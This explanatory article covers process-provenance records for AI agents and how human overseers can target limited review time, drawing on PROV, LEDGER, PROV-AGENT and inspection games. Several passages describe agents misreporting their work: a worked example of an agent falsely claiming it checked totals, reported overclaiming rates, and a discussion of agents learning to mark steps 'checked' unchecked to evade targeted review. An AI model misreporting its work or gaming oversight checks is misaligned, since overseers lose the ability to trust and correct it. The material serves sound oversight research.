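# Process provenance from AI agents as a guide for human oversight

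## What a record of an agent's work contains

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The software that runs it, the harness, passes its requests to those tools, returns the results and usually writes a log. Process provenance is a record of the agent's run that links each result to the steps, sources and checks behind it. Researchers in scientific computing have kept such records for about twenty years. Versions for AI agents are much newer, and their makers mostly want to help the overseer, the person responsible for checking the agent's work.

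An agent can take dozens of steps on a modest task, and in a long session it plans, inspects data, runs code, edits files and produces plots and reports. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that the bottleneck has therefore moved from producing work to auditing it. Reading every step would use up much of the time the agent saved, and overseers may still miss errors. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors when they had a verbose list of the agent's steps. So overseers, who are short of time, check a few steps and trust the rest.

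### A small example

Suppose a town's transport office asks an agent whether bus ridership rose after a fare cut in March. The agent opens the bus operator's monthly passenger counts and a newspaper article about the fare cut. It writes and runs a short script that compares April with January, makes a table of the figures, and reports that ridership rose 8 percent after the cut. It also says it checked the totals against the operator's.

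The trace of this run is the time-ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results. The agent's closing message is a self-report, its own account of what it did. The self-report is wrong about comparing totals, because the trace contains no such step. The agent's choice of January is a worse fault, because January is a slow month for buses every year and April would probably have had more riders with or without cheaper fares. The agent picked January after opening the article, whose author contrasts full buses in spring with empty ones in January.

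A reader can find both faults in the whole trace but not in the report alone, though in a real run the choice of January might be a single line among hundreds. Kim and colleagues write, "Visibility, however, is not the same as auditability." They observe that a reviewer often starts from a claim and works backward, asking what supports it, which file holds the evidence, what step produced that file and whether anything checked it. A flat trace contains the material for an answer, but the reviewer has to piece it together by hand, which takes more work the longer the session is. Process provenance is an attempt to piece it together beforehand.

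### The W3C PROV vocabulary

The usual vocabulary for such links comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) has three core concepts: entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or software. This meaning is broader than in "AI agent" and would include the transport office.

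Relations join these, with names in the past tense because they describe what has already happened. `used` links an activity to an entity it drew on, `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it, and `wasAttributedTo` links an entity to the agent responsible for it. In slightly simplified notation, the bus example comes out like this:

```
used(plan, counts)
used(plan, article)
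wasGeneratedBy(script, plan)
used(calculate, script)
used(calculate, counts)
wasGeneratedBy(figures, calculate)
used(tabulate, figures)
wasGeneratedBy(table, tabulate)
used(report, table)
used(report, article)
wasGeneratedBy(conclusion, report)
wasAttributedTo(conclusion, AI_agent)
```

The article appears twice because the model still had its text in context when writing the conclusion. A full log would list several more items there for the same reason. An overseer reads such a list from the bottom up, tracing the conclusion to the table, the table to the figures, the figures to the script, and the script to the planning step that drew on both sources, where January entered the analysis.

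W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an invented case of the same kind. Betty, a blogger, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the record and traces the chart back through two processing steps and the analyst who carried them out. She finds nothing wrong there, so she checks the government dataset the chart was based on, which lacks data from one zipcode. The record did not mark the dataset as faulty, but it gave Betty an order in which to look. An overseer reading an agent's fluent report often has a harder starting point because, unlike Betty, they suspect nothing in particular.

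### Where the practice came from

Scientists began using software to record their work when computational experiments came to involve too much data and too complex an analysis for a laboratory notebook, as Freire, Koop and colleagues explain in *Provenance for Computational Tasks* (2008). A record helped researchers interpret a result, verify that the procedure was acceptable, identify the inputs and, in some cases, reproduce the experiment. It also helped them deal with errors discovered late. For example, if researchers learn that a CT scanner was defective, they can follow the data dependencies and discount the results that relied on it.

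Reproducing published analyses remains difficult. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Samuel and Mietchen, who examined 10,388 published biomedical analysis notebooks whose declared software they could install. Of these, 1,203 ran to the end without error and 879 reproduced the original result.

*The First Provenance Challenge*, by Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues, describes a 2006 exercise in which sixteen teams tried out their provenance systems on the same workflow. The workflow aligned four brain scans with a reference scan, averaged them and turned slices of the average into pictures. The organisers set nine queries. One was to find everything that caused a certain picture to be as it was, and another was to find every alignment that ran on a Monday with a particular setting. None was to find the step most likely to be wrong. Most teams could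 tackle all nine queries, but the organisers could not tell whether the teams' answers were equivalent. They also noted that the field, seven years before PROV, lacked a consistent terminology.

The older format leaves out information needed to explain a workflow in which a model makes decisions. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of task B following task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. To explain that, the record needs at least the model version, its input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend PROV to include prompts, model responses and tool calls. In the bus example, the record lacks the reason for January, and adding more `used` relations would not supply it.

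### Captured, inferred and self-reported entries

Entries also differ in how they got into the record, which affects how far an overseer can rely on them. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts them into three groups. Software captures some entries during the run, such as the harness's log that the agent opened the counts and ran the script. A person or a model infers others afterwards, such as a judgement that the table supports the conclusion. The agent states the rest itself, such as the sentence about checking the totals, and the survey treats these entries as the weakest.

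K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant built by Brueckner and colleagues that runs on a scientist's own computer, is designed around this difference. It keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application writes a separate log by monitoring the agent's actions and fingerprinting every file they touch, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. The developers argue that "a record the agent could author would not be evidence about the agent". They had reason to be suspicious, because in their earlier benchmark, with nine models and three AI judges, overclaiming was the most common single failure, found in 31.4 percent of assessments.

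The captured log and the agent's own account are not fully separate. The log does not yet capture the software environment, so any account of which packages an analysis ran on comes from files the agent wrote. The agent has no dedicated tool for writing to the log, but it can run commands on the machine that holds it, so it may still be able to alter entries. Integrity means that recorded entries have not changed since the software wrote them, and completeness means that the record includes everything that happened. A captured log can lack either. An independent record comes from a system that neither the agent nor its operator's team controls, so a log on the researcher's own computer does not qualify.

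The agent's notebook still has some value because it can contain the agent's stated reason for picking January, which the log cannot. But that reason would be more text from the same model. Wang and colleagues class a reasoning trace as model output, which does not by itself establish what drove the choice. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's own claim of completion should not be sufficient proof, and that each obligation needs a connection to evidence that others can check independently. One such connection is a check link, which records that a named test or review examined a result. The bus table has no check link, which is a reason to examine it, though the software may have failed to record a check.

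Inferred entries add a second source of error. In LEDGER, a program extracts the trace by fixed rules, and then another AI agent groups the entries and links them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these groups and links are an interpretation. An overseer who follows them depends on the second agent's reading of the first agent's work.

### Influence and support

A painter may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, yet nobody would say that the painting derives from that paint. W3C gives this case to show that use plus generation is not enough for derivation; some influence has to pass from one thing to the other. Wang and colleagues go further and separate influence from justification. Four of their nine relations are easy to confuse, and each has its own test:

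| Relation | Test | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Did the harness supply this item to the step? The log gives the answer. | The harness supplied the article to the planning step. |
| Depend-on | Would the step have gone differently without the item? Someone has to rerun it to find out. | Yes, if a rerun without the article leads to a different baseline. |
| Derive | Is the new content a transformation of the old? | The figures derive from the passenger counts. |
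| Support | Taking the item as true, does it give enough reason to accept the claim? A third party reads both and judges. | The article gives no reason to believe the 8 percent. |

A support link records that a piece of evidence justifies a claim. PROV has no such link, because its relations describe how things came about and do not compare their contents. An article in a PROV record may therefore have shaped a conclusion without justifying it. LEDGER has support links and keeps them separate from `informs` links, which mark evidence that only shaped a later step. The distinction also matters when the answer is correct. *Correct Is Not Governed* notes that an agent can choose the expected action while relying on a draft or an expired waiver.

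Support is also the relation people will disagree about. The table shows that ridership was 8 percent higher in April than in January, so one reviewer might accept it as support for the statement that ridership rose 8 percent after the fare cut, while another who knows about seasonal changes would not. Wang and colleagues require annotators to decide in advance how much support is enough, and expect judgements to be irreproducible otherwise. For the same reason, they keep an agent's citations separate from adjudicated support links. A citation error occurs when the agent cites a source that a judge finds does not support the claim, and an attribution gap occurs when a source supports the claim but the agent never cites it.

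These distinctions underlie the survey's two main definitions. Execution provenance is a structured representation of a whole run, covering its artifacts, its steps, and the typed relations among them, including causal and procedural ones. Evidence tracing is a view of this representation. Of the recorded relations, it keeps only support, contradiction, invalidation and content derivation. Formally, if *G* is the graph of the run, evidence tracing is a projection π(*G*). The projection also adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from an item to a claim but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim. In the survey's worked example, the projection keeps seven of the graph's twenty relations and adds four candidate links.

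Different runs can have the same evidence view, so an overseer cannot reconstruct from it how the agent worked. In the bus example, the view would include a candidate link from the article to the conclusion, marking a possible contribution, but would omit what the overseer most needs to know, which is that the choice of January depended on the article. More detailed logging would not help, because no log yields Depend-on or Support, however detailed it is. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers of auditable agents to log at the level of steps and to spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a protocol for human judgement.

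The survey's authors started from fifteen works, followed citations in both directions and ended with 71: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. They screened these together, without an independent second coder, and describe the review as curated. They report three gaps: few systems combine fine-grained provenance with several uses, no benchmark tests the complete chain, and protection against tampering is seldom reported. Unlike the survey's definitions, these findings depend on the sample.

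### What a useful record would have to do

Targeted review means spending limited checking time on the steps where it is expected to prevent the most harm. An overseer can choose these steps by reading the record directly, or can rely on a monitor, a program (usually another language model) that reads the record and picks out what a person should check. Both approaches take more effort than reading only the output or opening a few steps at random, so they are worthwhile only if they help overseers find more of the errors that matter per minute spent.

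"Errors that matter" excludes trivial ones such as misspelled column headings, so a record that led overseers to ten of those would have failed. The January baseline matters because it could lead the office to extend a fare cut that did nothing. The minutes counted must include time spent reading the record itself. A fair comparison must also count overreliance, which is accepting an agent's wrong result as right, because an overseer who sees a neat chain of links from the conclusion back to the operator's file might stop checking before reaching the planning step.

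## How a record could direct limited review time: a simple model

To compare steps, an overseer needs four quantities for each one: the probability *p* that the step contains an error, the loss *L* that catching the error would prevent, the chance *d* that a reviewer who opens the step recognises the error, and the time *c* that the check takes. Opening a step prevents an expected loss of *pLd*. An overseer with a fixed amount of time should rank the steps by *pLd*/*c*, the expected loss prevented per minute, and work down the list until the time runs out.

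Two steps from the bus example, with illustrative numbers, show how the model works. The overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the table contains an error and a 20 percent chance that the planning step, where the agent chose January, does. A wrong table would cause the office 5 units of harm, and a wrong baseline 100. A reviewer would spot the table error 90 percent of the time in a one-minute check, and the bad baseline 50 percent of the time in a five-minute check. The table then scores 0.3 × 5 × 0.9 / 1 = 1.35 units a minute, and the planning step scores 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 / 5 = 2. The planning step therefore comes first, even though the table is more likely to be wrong and easier to check.

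Search theorists reached a similar formula in the 1960s. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher looking for a target in one of several boxes, where each look takes a known time and may miss the target even when it is there. Blackwell proved that the quickest search, on average, always opens the box where the next look has the highest chance of success per unit of time. This ratio is *pd*/*c*, without *L* because there is only one target.

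The ranking is exact when all checks take equally long. Otherwise it is a good rule of thumb, because choosing the best set of checks of different lengths is a knapsack problem. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own version of the ranking. Suppose ten minutes remain, and one check would prevent 6 units of loss in four minutes while another would prevent 10 in eight. The ranking puts the first check ahead because it prevents more loss per minute, but doing it leaves too little time for the second, which would have prevented more loss in total.

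The formula also treats the losses from different steps as separate, but in an agent's run they often overlap. A bad baseline spoils the figures, the table and the conclusion, and catching it at any of these points prevents the same loss. An overseer who has checked the planning step should therefore lower *L* for the later steps and rank them again.

Park and colleagues tested whether the extra factors make much difference compared with ranking by risk alone. Their formula multiplies the probability that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how readily someone could correct it, then divides by cost. They built 720 answers from public datasets, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong. But using the available evidence, fixed rules could repair about 102 of the errors selected by the full formula, compared with about 43 of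 those selected by risk alone.

Some of that gain comes from the design, since the type of error largely determined both the correctability scores and what counted as repairable. The errors were also artificial, and no human reviewed anything. When the researchers raised those scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The fuller formula also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, and in a breakdown by type it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. An overseer who favours easily corrected errors may review many wrong numbers without ever reaching the January baseline.

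### Which quantities a record can inform

A record is most directly useful for estimating *p*. A step with no check link, a claim with no support link, or a tool call that failed twice before succeeding is plausibly more likely to contain an error. To estimate how much more likely, the overseer needs past runs with known faults.

The dependency links help with *L* because they show how many later results depend on a step, but they do not show what anyone will do with those results. If the transport office has already decided to extend the fare cut, finding the bad baseline prevents little. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a related idea on 25 pairings of a human reader with a task. Ranking cases by the expected gain from the reader's input did better than ranking them by how close the decision was, but only where the input could still change which action was best.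 In a negative control, ranking by expected gain had no systematic advantage.

A record can both predict *c* and reduce it. The number of inputs gives a rough idea of how long the check will take, and a reviewer who can go straight from the 8 percent to the script and the input file doesn't spend ten minutes looking for them.

The chance of recognising an error, *d*, depends mostly on the reviewer's knowledge and on the display. The entry for the January baseline might appear on line 212 of a log, or beside a chart of monthly ridership with an obvious dip every winter. The record is the same, but *d* could be several times higher with the chart. A tidy display could also lower *d* by reassuring the reviewer. Designers can find out how a display affects *d* only by measuring how often people catch known errors in agent traces.

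### Sixty steps and twelve checks

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent's run has 60 steps, 6 of them faulty, and the overseer has time for 12 checks of equal length. The faults are equally serious, so only *p* and *d* matter.

If the overseer picks 12 steps at random, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being faulty, so the overseer opens 1.2 faulty steps on average. Suppose the record marks 15 steps "no check recorded", and 4 of the 6 faulty steps are among them. An overseer who checks 12 of those 15 opens an average of 12 × 4/15 = 3.2 faulty steps. With *d* = 0.65, the overseer finds an average of 0.78 errors by checking at random and 2.08 by checking marked steps.

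This comparison assumes that reviewers recognise errors equally well in both kinds of step, but they may not. Some steps have no recorded check because no test exists for them, and judgement calls such as the choice of a baseline are among the hardest to review. If *d* stays at 0.65 for random checks but falls below about 0.24 on flagged steps, targeting no longer does better than random checking, since 3.2 × 0.24 is roughly 0.78.

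The flag also has to be selective. If it marked 30 steps that still contained only 4 faults, 12 checks would reach an average of 1.6 of them, and at 40 steps the flag would be no better than random checking. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach the same conclusion about regulators who use AI to flag violations in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. They find that when human review capacity is the limit, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection. A harness that rarely records checks would flag nearly everything and give the overseer almost no guidance.

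By the formula, it is also better to check a flagged step a second time than to open an unflagged one. A flagged step starts with a 27 percent chance of being faulty. After a check that finds nothing, that falls to about 11 percent, which is still more than double the 4 percent for an unflagged step. This holds only if the two checks are independent, as they are in Lidbetter's boxes. A reviewer who missed a fault because they didn't know that January is a slow month will probably miss it again, so someone else should do the second check.

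### False marks

Suppose the agent falsely marks 3 of the 4 flagged faults as "checked", as the agent in the bus example did with the passenger totals. The flag then covers 12 steps, only 1 of which is faulty. An overseer who checks all 12 finds that 1 fault, while checking 12 steps at random would find 1.2 on average.

An overseer who checks only flagged steps cannot notice this. They find fewer faults than before, but they would also find fewer if the agent had improved.

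On these figures, occasional false marks do little damage. If some runs have honest marks and the rest have false ones, targeting still opens more faults overall unless about nine runs in ten have false marks. False marks become a serious problem when something makes them more likely at the steps that most need checking.

### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied that problem since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a test-ban treaty. The other side may tamper with the population the inspector samples.

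In the simplest inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other party chooses whether to comply or cheat. The inspector wants to spend effort on an inspection only if the other party is cheating, and that party wants to cheat only if there will be no inspection. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains that these preferences are circular, so if either side's choice is predictable, the other can exploit it. In equilibrium, both sides randomise.

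*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the equilibrium rates of inspection and cheating. Let *g* be the gain from cheating and *F* the penalty for being caught. If the inspector inspects with probability *y*, cheating yields *g* − *yF* on average, so the inspected party is indifferent between cheating and complying when *y* = *g*/*F*. Let *k* be the cost of an inspection and *r* the inspector's reward for a catch. If a share *x* of the inspected parties cheat, inspecting yields *xr* − *k* on average, so the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when *x* = *k*/*r*. Each side's equilibrium rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, so a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged, which is the paradox in the title.

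With 12 random checks among 60 steps, each step has a 20 percent chance of inspection. If reviewers always recognised a fault, a penalty of five times the gain would be enough to make cheating pointless. With *d* = 0.65, the penalty has to be about 7.7 times the gain. No penalty is large enough if the overseer opens only steps with no recorded check, because a cheat can mark the bad step "checked" and face no risk. In Lidbetter's version, the hider's best move is to use a box that the searcher never opens.

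*Carnival Booth* applies the argument to airport security. In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced a system that used profiles to select passengers for closer screening. The paper presents an algorithm that a terrorist cell could use to defeat the system, and concludes that random searches would be more secure.

The inspector can reveal the probabilities. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to the randomised schedule does better than one who cannot, because the other side then complies for as long as inspections remain. An overseer could likewise announce that it will check one step in twenty at random, provided nobody can predict which.

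### When software responds to a checking rule

These results assume that "the potential illegal action is carried out strategically", as *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) states. A smuggler acts strategically, but an agent that picked January because a newspaper article mentioned it does not. If the model's weights are fixed, its faults are ordinary mistakes, and it has no information about how the overseer picks steps, then changing the checking rule does not change where the faults occur. The overseer can then follow the flag every time without making it less accurate.

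Training can change this. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. This definition makes no claim about what the model wants. They trained one model to solve programming problems and another to flag bad solutions, and adjusted the rewards for both during training. Hallucinations fell by as much as 52 percent, partly because the solver learned to abstain on harder problems. So software can respond to the chance of getting caught if its developers train it on the outcomes of review. If developers reward an agent for runs in which the overseer finds no problems, and the overseer opens only steps that aren't marked "checked", training may favour marking steps as checked without checking them.

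An agent could also respond to the checking rule without further training if the rule is in its instructions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits alongside triggered ones because agents may learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. Developers can produce much the same effect, without any strategy on the agent's part, if they fix only the faults that flagged checks find. The remaining faults will increasingly be ones that the flag misses.

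### What random checks add

One compromise is to spend 9 checks on flagged steps and 3 on unflagged steps chosen at random. On average, the reviewer then opens about 2.5 faulty steps if the marks are honest (9 × 4/15 + 3 × 2/45) and about 1.06 if they are false (9 × 1/12 + 3 × 5/48).

| How the overseer spends 12 checks | Faulty steps opened, honest marks | Faulty steps opened, false marks |
|---|---|---|
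| All at random | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All on flagged steps | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 flagged, 3 random unflagged | 2.5 | 1.06 |

*Illustrative figures. Multiply by 0.65 for errors found.*

The mixture is poor insurance against false marks, because the overseer gives up about 0.7 of a fault when the marks are honest and gains only 0.06 when they are false. Whatever the chance of false marks, one of the two simpler rules opens at least as many faults on average as the mixture. The case for the 3 random checks must therefore rest on deterrence, where the agent or its developers respond to review, and on what the checks reveal about the steps that the flag misses.

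The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seeks that second benefit on a large scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. One targets suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax. The other takes a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and other features, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall and to find new kinds of non-compliance. The researchers simulated different selection rules on audits from 2006 to 2014. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted yield brought in good revenue but gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Including a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and an overseer who checked steps at random would similarly spend time on sound ones.

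With honest marks, each unflagged step has a 3 in 45 chance of a random check, so each fault found in those checks counts as 15 in the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues propose the same weighting for a scheme in which a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. They draw the sample only after the answer and the flag are fixed, and hide the draw from both models. They also warn against recording an unreviewed answer as correct. Their estimate is unbiased for the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. In the 60-step example, a reviewer who recognises 65 percent of errors will underestimate the faults among unflagged steps by 35 percent on average, unless they correct for the errors they miss.

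A reviewer learns very little about a single run from three checks. They would find no faults 87 percent of the time if the marks are honest and 71 percent of the time if the marks are false. Over a hundred similar runs, however, the reviewer would find about 9 faults among the random checks if the marks are honest and about 20 if they are false. That difference is enough to show that something is wrong with the marks, whether or not the agent responds to the checking rule.

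Random checks also catch faults that recur. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. A given deficiency has a 32 percent chance of being found in one audit and about a 69 percent chance over three. If the overseer in the 60-step example checked only at random, a fault that appeared in every run would have a 13 percent chance of being found each time and about an even chance within five runs. If the overseer makes 3 random checks among the 45 unflagged steps, a recurring fault in one of those steps has about a 4 percent chance of being found per run and an even chance within about 16 runs. If the overseer opens only flagged steps, an unflagged fault can recur indefinitely.

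## Provenance systems built for agents and what their demonstrations show

The 60-step example assumed a record that marked which steps had checks. Several research groups have built software that could produce a similar record, and three of these systems get their data in different ways. PROV-AGENT (August 2025) records an agent from inside the agent's program. LEDGER (August 2026) runs beside an ordinary session and copies its transcript. AgentTrails (July 2026) works from a saved log.

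### PROV-AGENT

PROV-AGENT extends the entities, activities and agents of W3C PROV with classes for the parts of an AI agent's work. Souza and colleagues define an `AIAgent` as a kind of PROV agent. Each time it runs a tool, the system records an `AgentTool` activity. If the tool calls a language model, the system also records an `AIModelInvocation`, which uses a `Prompt` and generates a `ResponseData` entity. A `wasInformedBy` relation links the tool's activity to the model call, and `wasAttributedTo` links the response to the agent. Steps without AI, such as a simulation, are `Task` activities in the same graph. A reader can therefore trace a model's response back to the sensor reading that preceded it, which is hard when an agent framework keeps prompts and responses in a separate log.

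To capture all this, programmers put a decorator, a one-line label, above each tool's Python function. Flowcept, open-source recording software from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then saves the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. Programmers also wrap the language model in an object called `FlowceptLLM`, which saves each prompt and response along with the model's name, provider and settings. According to Flowcept's *Data Schemas*, the software stores everything in only two kinds of record, Workflow and Task, and uses identifiers to link them.

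The design depends on the agent's programmer, who can forget to decorate a tool. Even a decorated tool leaves no entry if the settings file doesn't enable instrumentation. The Flowcept documentation warns that the software then ignores the decorators and the function runs as usual. In either case, the overseer gets an incomplete record and no error message. Brueckner and colleagues gave K-Dense BYOK a separate log to avoid capturing provenance from inside the agent's own program.

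### A bad decision in a 3D print

Souza and colleagues demonstrate PROV-AGENT on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. The printer builds a part layer by layer while sensors collect data. For each layer, a physics model on a supercomputer simulates the effects of different settings for the next layer, and an analysis routine scores the options. A language model (GPT-4o) then picks an option based on the scores, the users' guidance and its own previous decisions. Because each decision is an input to the next and workflows of this kind can run to thousands of iterations, one early mistake can affect many later decisions.

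Suppose someone notices that the decision for layer 2 was wrong. The record lets them work backward, here in simplified form:

```
Agent_Decision_2
  from Agent_Tool_2
    informed by LLM_Invocation_2 (Prompt_2, Response_2)
    used Scores_2          from Model_Evaluation_2
    used Control_Result_2  from Physics_Model_2, from Sensor_Data_2
    used Agent_Decision_1
```

They would probably open the prompt and response first. If the scores clearly favoured one option and the response misread them, the fault lies in the model call. If the response followed the scores, the scores themselves may be wrong, and the reader would next check the evaluation routine, the physics model and the sensor data. If the response relied on the decision for layer 1, the reader would repeat these checks on that decision. The links also run forward, so the reader can list every later decision that used the bad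 one.

This lets the reviewer open perhaps six items instead of searching a log of the whole print, which lowers *c*, the time a check takes. The forward links help with *L*, the loss that a catch would prevent. But the demonstration doesn't help with *p*, the probability that a given step is wrong, because each of its queries about errors starts from a known error. One begins, "Given that a hallucination was identified".

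The fault in layer 2 was also hypothetical. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that "mimics" the printing one.

### Asking questions in plain language

Few overseers can write database queries, so the Oak Ridge group added an AI agent that turns typed questions into query code. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*. The language model works from a summary of the record's fields and a few example values instead of the full record, so a long run is no harder to query than a short one.

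The researchers tested it on 20 questions with known correct queries. GPT-4 averaged 0.06 out of 1 with only basic instructions, and 0.97 after the researchers added worked examples, a description of the data and written guidelines, such as which field to use for filtering by time. GPT-4 also judged the answers for these figures, and each of the two models tried as judges slightly favoured its own answers. Every model had the most difficulty with analytical questions that involved graph-like data, and tracing an error back through a run also requires following a graph.

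In a live demonstration, a chemist questioned the agent about a simulation of ethanol running on the Frontier supercomputer. When asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, the agent answered 81, but ethanol has 9. The record was correct, but the agent had added up the atoms of every molecule in the run, which included 9 in ethanol and 9 in each of the eight pairs of fragments made by breaking one bond. A chemist would spot this error immediately, but an overseer asking about an unfamiliar analysis might not, and would then have a second agent's mistake to deal with. Flowcept also logs the query agent's prompts and responses in the same format, so an overseer who doubted the answer could trace it.

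The system also includes an anomaly detector, which bears directly on *p*. It checks the recorded values, and measures such as processor use, for statistical outliers and tags the steps where it finds them. It could plausibly catch a sensor reading ten times the usual size, but the January baseline in the bus example would not stand out, because its passenger count is normal for January.

### LEDGER

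Kim and colleagues built LEDGER for sessions in which nobody has prepared the agent's tools in advance. Their prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends LEDGER a signal at fixed moments, such as when the user submits a prompt, before and after a tool call, and at the end of a turn. LEDGER saves these signals and copies the session transcript unchanged. The transcript is the main source because the signals may miss some tool calls. A program then sorts the transcript's lines into Trace Records by fixed rules, and it flags unfamiliar kinds of lines instead of dropping them.

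Another AI agent, the tracer, builds everything above the Trace Records. It groups related records into Evidence Nodes, which are either actions (such as a command and its output) or objects (such as a file, plot or table). It then groups Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, each of which is a phase of the task: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim. Finally, it connects the nodes with six types of edge.

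| Edge | Meaning | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work. | The office's question frames the analysis. |
| `uses` | A step takes something as input. | The calculation uses the passenger counts. |
| `produces` | A step creates or changes something. | The calculation produces the figures. |
| `informs` | A finding shapes a later step. | The article informs the choice of January. |
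| `checked_by` | A named test or review examines a result. | None, because the agent never compared the totals. |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim. | The table supports "April was 8 percent above January". |

PROV has close equivalents of `uses` and `produces`. The `checked_by` and `supports` relations are the valuable additions for targeted review, because the absence of either can raise an overseer's estimate of *p*. Overseers using the current dashboard have to notice these absences themselves. Kim and colleagues list better display of unsupported claims and unchecked results as future work.

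### From a claim back to its tests

In one of LEDGER's two case studies, an agent was asked to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function had to find a shortest path that visits a given series of points in order. The agent declared the work complete and reported one passing test run.

A reviewer who follows the `supports` edges back from that claim reaches the changed files, a documentation update, a test run, a check that the function could be imported and a final review of the changes. Further back, the graph shows two stages of work that appear as a single function in the finished code. The agent first wrote a version that passed its tests. It then looked at how NetworkX's existing functions handle a requested point that doesn't exist, added a guard for that case, wrote a test for the guard and ran the tests again.

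The first passing run tested the order of visits on networks with and without weights, but not missing points. The agent's closing message did not make this distinction. An overseer with five minutes now knows that the guard was a late repair with its own test, and might sensibly check it first.

The graph also makes it easy to overlook that the agent wrote the tests. The user's instructions allowed the path to pass through the same point twice. If the agent had misread this and forbidden repeats, it could have made the same mistake in both the function and its test. The test would then have passed, and the `checked_by` edge would have looked the same.

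In the other case study, on hourly air-quality data, the dashboard linked a reported daily pattern to a plot, the tables behind it and a script that had crashed on its first run because an optional package was missing. The dashboard also showed a table of missing values beside the results.

### Why the inferred layers deserve less trust

Anyone can rerun LEDGER's parser on the same transcript and should get the same Trace Records. They can also compare each record with the original line. The graph's edges, however, are a language model's judgements, which Kim and colleagues say "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong". They recommend building the graph repeatedly from one session to see whether the same edges appear each time, but have not yet published such a test.

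Small error rates add up along a path. If a claim is four links from its source and each link is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole path is right about 81 percent of the time. (The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate.)

Some tracer errors also do more harm than others. A missed `supports` edge means the overseer spends a few minutes checking a sound claim, whereas a false `checked_by` edge may lead the overseer to skip a faulty step. The tracer could thus accidentally do the same damage as the agent's false marks did in the 60-step example. This might be especially likely where the working agent has confidently described a check that never took place.

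There is some evidence that models lose important details when they condense logs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that stored readable session logs alongside its code. The AI-written summaries of these logs shortened or obscured the agent's decisions "in notable ways". The paper suggests instructing the agent more explicitly to preserve those decisions.

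LEDGER's own safeguard is to keep the raw records one click away. The dashboard also shows the tracer's model calls, so a reviewer can tell an error by the agent from an error in the graph. The raw records help only if people open them, and opening all of them would use up the time the graph was meant to save. A reasonable compromise would be to open only the records behind the `supports` and `checked_by` edges on which the main conclusion rests.

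### AgentTrails

Many agent runs leave only a chronological log. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step attempt to recover the dependencies from such logs.

First, a program collects the identifiers in each tool's output, such as filenames, web addresses and storage codes. If an identifier appears in the arguments of a later call, the program links the output to that call. Formally, it links an output *e* of call *j* to call *i* if *K*(*e*) ∩ refs(args*ᵢ*) ≠ ∅ and *j* < *i*, where *K*(*e*) is the set of the output's identifiers and refs(args*ᵢ*) is the set mentioned in the later call. Second, the program looks for weaker matches, such as a shared value, search term or column name, and stores these only as candidates. Third, a language model proposes corrections to the graph. The program accepts a correction only if it refers to nodes that exist, respects the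 order of events and fits the format. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reader can see which ones involved a model.

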